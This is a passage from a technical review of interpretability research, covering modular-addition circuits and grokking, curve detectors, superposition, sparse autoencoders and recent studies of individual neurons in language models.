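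So the formula adds slightly better than the network does. That is strong evidence that the algorithm is responsible for the correct answers, but the formula does not fully describe the network, because it leaves 5% of the logits' variance unexplained. The simple formulas for individual neurons also did not fit 79 of them well, and the 2023 paper describes the products of cosines without fully explaining how neurons that can only add and cut off at zero multiply.

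### Grokking

The same model soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on these pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported such delayed generalisation in 2022, called it grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished model used, they could look for them earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything but the five frequencies from the outputs, and it shows how well the circles work on their own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only those five, so it shows how well the model does without the circles.

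Up to about epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the model was memorising pairs and not using the circles. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall because the model increasingly used the circles. Test performance jumped only in the third phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when training removed the memorised answers.

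The probable cause is weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Both solutions fit the training data, but the circles do so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours them. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, these models did not grok. With enough training pairs, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together, without a delay.

The sudden jump in performance therefore came from a gradual process that the usual performance curve did not show. These measures would not have given advance warning of the jump, because computing them requires knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when it will come. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also describe three stages, but theirs are memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. They too attribute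 the process to competition between reducing the loss and shrinking the weights.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on modular addition do not all learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm described above the "clock" and reported a second one. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention. Constant attention weights every position equally, whatever the input, so it can only add the two embeddings.

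Adding or averaging two points on a circle gives a point inside it. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies towards 3, as does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices. This takes an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can supply, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The score at each frequency is

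$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor makes the pizza less reliable when the inputs are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums are different. For 50 + 80 with the five frequencies above, the pizza formula would give the correct answer a score of about 3.9, compared with 5 from the clock formula.

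Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a constant-attention model's embedding down to a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The model with ordinary attention scored 100% with three. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention model's logits, and the clock formula accounted for 75%.

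Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp transition from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. The two algorithms don't account for all the models they trained. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer passed their test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so many of the failures may be imperfect circles, but some models had arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. They left those models for later study.

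Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the clock and the pizza are really the same. Instead of examining neurons one by one, they took all the neurons that share a frequency and looked at the shape that their inputs trace out together over every pair of numbers. Each of these neurons receives roughly

$$\cos(w_ka+\phi)+\cos(w_kb+\phi')$$

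where the phases $\phi$ and $\phi'$ set the positions on the circle to which the neuron responds most. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the shape is a filled disc, as in the pizza. If they vary independently, it is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock's bare circle cannot arise in either case.

The researchers trained 703 networks of each design, and the two kinds of attention gave almost indistinguishable results. Both produced discs, as did the clock model published by Zhong and colleagues. In that model, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance. A simpler network that receives the two embeddings side by side produced a torus. Because flattening a torus in a particular way gives a disc, the researchers treat all the networks as members of one family and conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not occur in practice.

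That seems right about what enters the MLP, but some of the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured later in the network remain. The final scores depended on the distance between the inputs much more strongly in one of their two example models than in the other. The slopes of the scores with respect to the two inputs were nearly identical in one model (99% similarity) but not in the other (33%).

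### How neurons that add can multiply

The clock's identities require products, and it is still unclear from the story so far where those come from. He and colleagues' analysis of modular addition supplies an answer. It is easiest to follow for a neuron that squares its input, which is the case they treat mathematically, although they also ran experiments with ReLU and saw the same patterns. Squaring a sum of two cosines produces a product of them, and the product contains the angle the model needs:

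$$2\cos(w_ka+\phi)\cos(w_kb+\phi)=\cos(w_k(a+b)+2\phi)+\cos(w_k(a-b))$$

Each neuron also produces unwanted terms, such as the one in $a-b$. Training deals with them collectively. The neuron's output weights form a cosine wave at the same frequency, with exactly twice the phase of its input weights. Within each frequency, the neurons' phases spread evenly around the circle. When the network adds up all their votes, most of the unwanted terms cancel, and the remainder is proportional to

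$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))+\tfrac12\cos(w_k(2a-c))+\tfrac12\cos(w_k(2b-c))$$

He and colleagues call the combined result a flawed indicator, meaning an imperfect version of a function that is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. The flaw is the last two terms. For 50 + 80, they give half-strength votes to 100 (twice 50) and to 47 (twice 80, modulo 113). The right answer still wins. A little algebra turns the whole expression into

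$$2\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This is the pizza algorithm's formula with a square in place of the absolute value. The pizza algorithm therefore does poorly on numbers on opposite sides of the circle because its neurons multiply by applying a nonlinear function to a sum, which supports treating these networks as one family.

The same work explains why a neuron ends up with one frequency. A neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. These frequencies compete, and the one that starts out largest, with its input and output phases best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery. The numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 therefore have no special significance, since another random start would have produced a different set.

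### What recurs from one network to the next

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) makes the boldest claim for universality, the idea that different networks arrive at similar solutions. It likens all the solutions to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large modular problem into small ones. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

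Dividing this way requires a composite modulus, and 113 is prime. But a neuron tuned to one frequency is active only when the answer belongs to a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset (an exact coset would be all the numbers with the same remainder). Other frequencies put different numbers close together, so combining a few frequencies leaves only one possible answer. When the modulus was 66, which is composite, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets.

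The theory also predicts that, if frequencies are picked at random, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the formula gives at least a 90% chance that six frequencies will score the right answer above every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. McCracken and colleagues found logarithmic growth in trained networks over a wide range of moduli. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trained embedding, which uses every available frequency. They don't know why adding an embedding or a second layer changes this.

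They agree because they leave out the details of how the weights carry out each step. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both fit the template, and so would many programs nobody has observed. The template is still informative because a lookup table would not fit it.

Earlier work had already tested universality on a broader class of problems. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always amounts to a third. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, and there the order matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve all such problems with matrices. Mathematicians can assign to each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices reproduces the group's operation, and the simplest such assignments are its irreducible representations. For modular addition they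 are rotations, one for each frequency. A network could store $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ in its embeddings, multiply them in the MLP and score each candidate by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct combination.

In a network trained on rearrangements of five objects, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Keeping just these two lowered the loss by 70%. However, networks from different training runs differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence that networks share principles (weak universality) but not circuits (strong universality).

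This explanation had the same kinds of support as the one for addition, yet another team rejected it. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Stander and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements under identical conditions in 2024 and concluded that they used cosets, without any matrix multiplication. (That two explanations can fit the same network is a problem well beyond arithmetic.)

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if different). The proof assumes neurons that square their inputs, idealised gradient descent and training on the complete table of combinations. It establishes what the neurons' weights converge to, but how best to describe what the neurons do together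 can still be disputed.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared many learning rules on addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based algorithm, but with very different numbers of neurons. The usual method effectively used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Making the training signal equally strong for every neuron raised that to 254 and lowered test accuracy by about two percentage points. The spread-out circuits withstood the deletion of neurons better, while the compact ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their idle neurons. The number of neurons involved in a computation therefore depends partly on the learning rule, even when the algorithm is the same.

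The circular arrangement recurs most reliably. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition and reports that the last layer usually takes shape before the embedding does.

### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the usual Fourier transform had made multiplication modulo 113 look much messier than it is. Researchers who applied this transform to networks that had learned the task found every frequency present, rather than a short list like the five for addition.

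Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and discrete logarithms do the same for whole numbers modulo 113. Each number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, modulo 113, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent. For example, 50 is $3^{66}$ and 80 is $3^{19}$. Adding the exponents gives 85, and $3^{85}$ is 45, which is the remainder when 50 × 80 = 4,000 is divided by 113. Exponents wrap around at 112, so multiplying modulo 113 is the same task as adding modulo 112, with the numbers relabelled.

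Nguyen trained a transformer with the same dimensions and settings as the one that Nanda and colleagues used, again on 30% of the pairs, and it grokked over about the same stretch of epochs. The embedding's rows were then put in order of their logarithms before the Fourier transform. This one change had a dramatic effect:

| Measure | Ordinary order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding's frequencies (Gini coefficient, from 0 for even to 1 for fully concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
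| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The weights were the same in both columns. The logarithm scrambles the order of the numbers, so a smooth wave in one order looks like noise in the other. Earlier researchers correctly found that all the ordinary frequencies were present, but this did not mean the algorithm was complicated.

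The four frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 distinguishes even exponents from odd ones, and the numbers with even exponents are exactly the perfect squares modulo 113. At frequencies 2, 8 and 56, a number and its negative (such as 45 and 68) have identical positions, so only frequency 47 distinguishes them. This allows a strong test. If the account is right, deleting frequency 47 should leave the network unable to distinguish the correct product from its negative. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for addition. Nguyen found the same kind of solution for ten primes and, at 113, in about 80% of training runs, though what the other runs learned is unknown.

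### What the researchers knew beforehand

Researchers needed some number theory to think of reordering the embedding by powers of 3. The mathematics of these tasks was complete long before the networks existed, so they could use it to decide which patterns to look for and to recognize them when they appeared. Even so, multiplication went unexplained for some time. For a network trained on photographs or text, there may be no established theory to suggest the right coordinates, and a failed search for structure would look just like the first column of the table.

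The transformer for addition was easier to explain because it is small and does only one task, whereas large language models do arithmetic alongside many other tasks. It has roughly 227,000 parameters, and a computer can run it on all 12,769 inputs, so researchers can check the explanation against every one. Even with a network this small, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work, and they warned that their measures apply only to small networks on this particular task.

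Lillicrap and Kording doubt that interesting networks have short descriptions. Modular addition has the further advantage that a short description was certain to exist, because the task is a single line of arithmetic. Strikingly, training reached a compact method that generalises, when it could have stopped at a table of memorised answers. The case can't show how much of a network the same analysis would leave unexplained if the task consisted largely of separate facts.

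In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) think that theory can take over some of the work. They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, and hope for a mechanics of learning that would relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology. The proofs about single-frequency neurons are a small example, since they start from the training process and derive structures that others had found by taking trained networks apart.

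### Curve detectors

Curve detection in the vision model InceptionV1 tests whether researchers can recover a learned algorithm without a ready-made theorem to guide them. No one trained the network specifically to detect curves, but researchers know what a curve is and can draw as many examples as they like. The network's curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace every connection back to the image.

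*Curve Detectors*, an article from the Circuits group, focuses on ten neurons in one layer, especially unit 379. One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. The strongest responses came almost entirely from curves at the right orientation. Weak responses were far more common and much harder to interpret. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

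Drawn curves gave a cleaner test. Some simple drawings excited the neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. Angles also excited it somewhat, and rounding them into arcs strengthened the response. But barely perceptible changes to a drawing could alter the response by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the neuron's usual behaviour but not everything it does.

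Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then worked out from the weights how earlier layers build these neurons out of lines and edges. They rebuilt the circuit by hand, without training, by writing a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handwritten neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones do. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because a vague one isn't enough to set the weights. The result shows that the explanation is sufficient to produce a curve detector, though the trained neurons may contain further details that comparing responses to drawn curves would not reveal.

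The curve circuit is therefore only partly comparable to the modular addition network. In modular addition, ten waves made up more than 99% of a weight matrix, and the explanation covered the whole task. The curve circuit is one part of a much larger network, and its description is good but not exact.

The list of curve detectors was also incomplete. The ten neurons were supposed to cover every orientation between them, but *Curve Detectors* shows two large gaps at the top of the range. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to look for features that no single neuron represents, and reported additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the original set.

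## Are single neurons the right units of explanation?

The explanation of the curve circuit depended on knowing what its neurons detect, because that is how we interpret a weight from an edge detector to a curve detector. Many neurons are much harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. If a strong weight connects this neuron to a later part of the network, we can't tell from the weight alone whether that part is using the neuron's response to Korean, to citations or to some mixture.

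Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons can be polysemantic for different reasons, some of them uninteresting. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features as perpendicular directions, which happen to lie at 45° to the neurons' axes. Each neuron's value then depends on both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Another cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation of the axes could separate them all. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* sets out to correct the common habit of using the two terms interchangeably.

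### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example of superposition puts three features in a plane, as arrows of length 1 that are 120° apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The network represents the features in an input by adding up their arrows. To read a feature back, a later part of the network multiplies the resulting vector by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adds the products. Doing this with an arrow and itself gives 1, and doing it with an arrow and either of the other two gives −½.

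| Features present | Vector | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the ReLU removes the unwanted readings and the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two are present, they interfere, and each appears at half strength. When three are present, they cancel out, and the output is the same as when none are.

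The benefit of the triangular arrangement depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. A network that gave the first two features an axis each would miss the third whenever it appeared, which is on 1% of inputs. The triangle causes interference only when two or more features are present together, which happens on about 0.03% of inputs. If each feature were present half the time, both figures would be 50%, and the advantage would mostly disappear.

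Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements without help. They gave small networks artificial features, each of which was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A network had to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the features' directions, and a negative offset $b$ lets the network discard small amounts of interference. One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other arrangements. Without the ReLU, it never stored more than five.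 The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, an investigator has to find the features' directions without knowing how many there are. Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. They studied a transformer with a single layer, whose MLP had 512 neurons. The autoencoder's encoder takes those 512 activations, $x$, and computes a strength for each candidate feature:

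$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i$$

Its dictionary contains a direction $d_i$ of length 1 for each feature, and the decoder uses these to rebuild the activations:

$$\hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the offsets to minimise

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the triangle, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce the same vector as strengths of 1½, 1½ and ½, but the penalty is smaller for the first set, which totals 2 rather than 3½.

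A more powerful method could recover features 1 and 2 at full strength from their combined vector, since no other combination of two or fewer features produces it. Bricken and colleagues avoided the strongest methods of this kind because they worried that these would find features that the model's next layer could not extract. An autoencoder processes its input in much the same way as an MLP does, so it should be about as able to extract features.

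They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096. Some features responded to Arabic script or DNA sequences and did not correspond to any single neuron. A human rater scored samples of features and neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The loss function does not include the model's output, so the researchers could check whether a feature's effect on the output fitted its apparent meaning as a partly independent test.

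Results like these led many researchers to adopt autoencoders, and companies to build the large public collections of them. But the sparsity penalty can distort what an autoencoder finds. In the triangle, features 1 and 2 together make a vector of length 1. A fourth dictionary entry in that direction could represent the pair with a total strength of 1 instead of 2. If the two features often occur together, the penalty therefore favors learning the combination as though it were a feature. In larger dictionaries, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. A narrow feature can also activate in place of a broad one, so that the broad feature does not activate on some cases its label seems to cover.

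Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. The difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ becomes an error term with no interpretation, and circuits built from autoencoder features may have to include it, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The dictionaries also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, from different random starts, shared only about 30% of their features. Autoencoders can also produce readable features from networks with random weights.

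These faults matter more because the features are not clearly the best tool for any practical job. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines steered models better than the features did, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that the features had little benefit over ordinary probes for detecting concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results on detecting harmful requests and cut back its research on autoencoders.

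### How few neurons are enough?

In 2026 several groups re-examined whether researchers had been right to replace neurons as the unit of explanation. The resulting debate involves at least four questions, which people on both sides sometimes treat as one. They are whether a model uses only a few neurons at a time, whether people can describe those neurons, whether the neurons have much effect on the output, and whether understanding many such neurons is enough to explain the complicated things they do together. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next.

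Arora and colleagues began with sparsity. Their test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure $m$ is the lead of the right verb's logit over the wrong one. To test a proposed circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated how much of the lead survived:

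$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's components to their averages, which should eliminate the lead.

Two changes from earlier work made neurons look much better. Researchers had usually compared autoencoder features with the MLP's output, the vector that it adds to the residual stream. That vector already mixes the contributions of all the neurons, so its axes have no special significance. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP. For each input, RelP treats a nonlinearity as multiplication by the factor it applied, so one backward pass is enough.

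With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, which matched the autoencoders. RelP only chose the neurons, and the scores came from running the original model, so a mistaken attribution could have made the circuit larger than necessary but could not have made a bad circuit look good. However, the sentences followed four simple templates, and agreement is an easy task for a model of this size.

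In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on general text. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLPs consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. In a model with an average loss of 2, that rise would reduce the typical probability of the correct token from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

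This is a modest cost, but the percentage hides how many neurons remain. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same limit of 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold, however, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other families of dense models (those without separate experts) showed the same pattern to different degrees:

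| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The 92.2% figure also leaves out the model's shared expert, a block that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept was about 18% rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

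An expert's neurons may respond strongly to only a few distinct tokens partly because the router sends the expert a narrow selection. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The model that Tigges and colleagues used might behave differently, because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

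One experiment needed only 200 neurons and another needed 286,000 because the second was a harder test. The first had to preserve only a preference between two verbs, with all other neurons set to their average activations. The second had to preserve the model's predictions about all kinds of text, with all other neurons set to zero, which also removes any constant contribution from the weaker neurons. Choosing neurons by their effect on the output, rather than by the strength of their activations, might also require far fewer. Still, the large numbers are a problem for explaining a whole prediction neuron by neuron, and they grow with the size of the model.

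### What counts as one job?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes a stronger claim than sparsity. It argues that the group that found the original polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, which included Cammarata, misread them. The leading example of superposition was a car detector whose output spread into a set of dog neurons. The group assumed that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found no later neuron that reads the combination.

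Neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had also seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. Cammarata, who blames the architecture, retrained the network with modern improvements that help deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to between 99% and 100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. In the smaller ones, a neuron responded to a broader category, such as many kinds of car, rather than to cars and something unrelated.

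That is good evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features to share them, at least in this kind of network. It doesn't show that every feature has its own neuron. A sparse autoencoder recovered curve detectors in the original InceptionV1 that no single neuron represents. Evidence from other vision networks has favoured combinations of neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found that human observers could interpret dictionary features more easily than neurons, especially in the deepest layers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about AlexNet, an early image classifier, using its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is old and that older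 architectures went wrong in their deep layers. Repeating these experiments on the retrained networks would test that reply.

Cammarata uses the neuron pole as the unit of explanation for language models. In most current models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

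Better tools and newer models probably explain some of this large difference, as does the definition of a job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, while someone who had watched it develop would see one job with an offshoot. Weak activations are also hard to classify. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these count depends on the investigator's threshold. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90% as a rough guide. The figure would be more persuasive if raters who did not know the hypothesis applied a definition fixed in advance. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the claim.

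Tigges and colleagues avoid part of the problem by studying what a neuron does in the computation, whether or not the texts that activate it seem alike. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group cases with similar connections into modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all their influence. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

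AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions made correct predictions. Given only a description, a model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since "mentions Colorado" would pass this test even if the neuron responded equally well to Utah. In simulation, a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

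Such descriptions are only as good as the text used to produce them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so a theory should work on unfamiliar inputs. The essay proposes testing neurons on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests a useful minimum standard: an explanation should help us predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would. Neither Goodfire paper resolves this concern. Earlier researchers also found that their explanations of neurons changed when they changed the dataset.

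### What a neuron adds to the output

Nearly all the evidence for polysemantic neurons comes from the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, studied neurons' outputs instead. They considered three objections to using neurons as units of explanation: a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, representations change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

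A neuron in an MLP can add only one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to translate these vectors into words. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Judged by its output, the neuron has one function, even though its inputs make it plainly polysemantic and an automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

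In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. To test the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The third objection was partly right, because making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

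A sceptic might not treat the "John" neuron as a complete success, because the apostle and the program have only the word "John" in common. Something else in the model has to track which John the text is about. Reading a neuron's outputs shows what it contributes without explaining why, so a full account also has to cover its inputs.

Changing individual neurons has the effects that such readings suggest. Arora and colleagues gave Llama a set of 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and varied the activation of one neuron associated with state capitals. In most cases, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search,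 but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons also avoids the need to train an autoencoder.

### From neurons to whole behaviours

For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues' automatic method found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named a different state's capital.

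These results show that the chosen neurons take part in the reasoning, but they don't explain what 234 other influential neurons do. The researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, since preserving just over 80% of the behaviour in the agreement task required about 100,000 of them among 1,000 neurons. Nobody can read a diagram of that size, even if every neuron has a good label, so Arora and colleagues want better ways to group neurons.

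Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition throughout a model would create too much interference, and expects it in the residual stream but not in the MLPs. The stream has less room to represent features separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons for each dimension, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. Their outputs would overlap even if every neuron had exactly one function. To find out what the stream contains at some point, an investigator would still need directions, whether from an autoencoder, a lens or the neurons' own output vectors.

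### Training networks to be easier to read

Researchers could train a network to be easier to understand instead of looking for the best way to take apart a finished one. Bricken and colleagues tried this by limiting how many neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case to one. This made superposition impossible, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a model that has one neuron, which can only be on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly on A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The average losses are

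$$\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln 2\approx0.69$$

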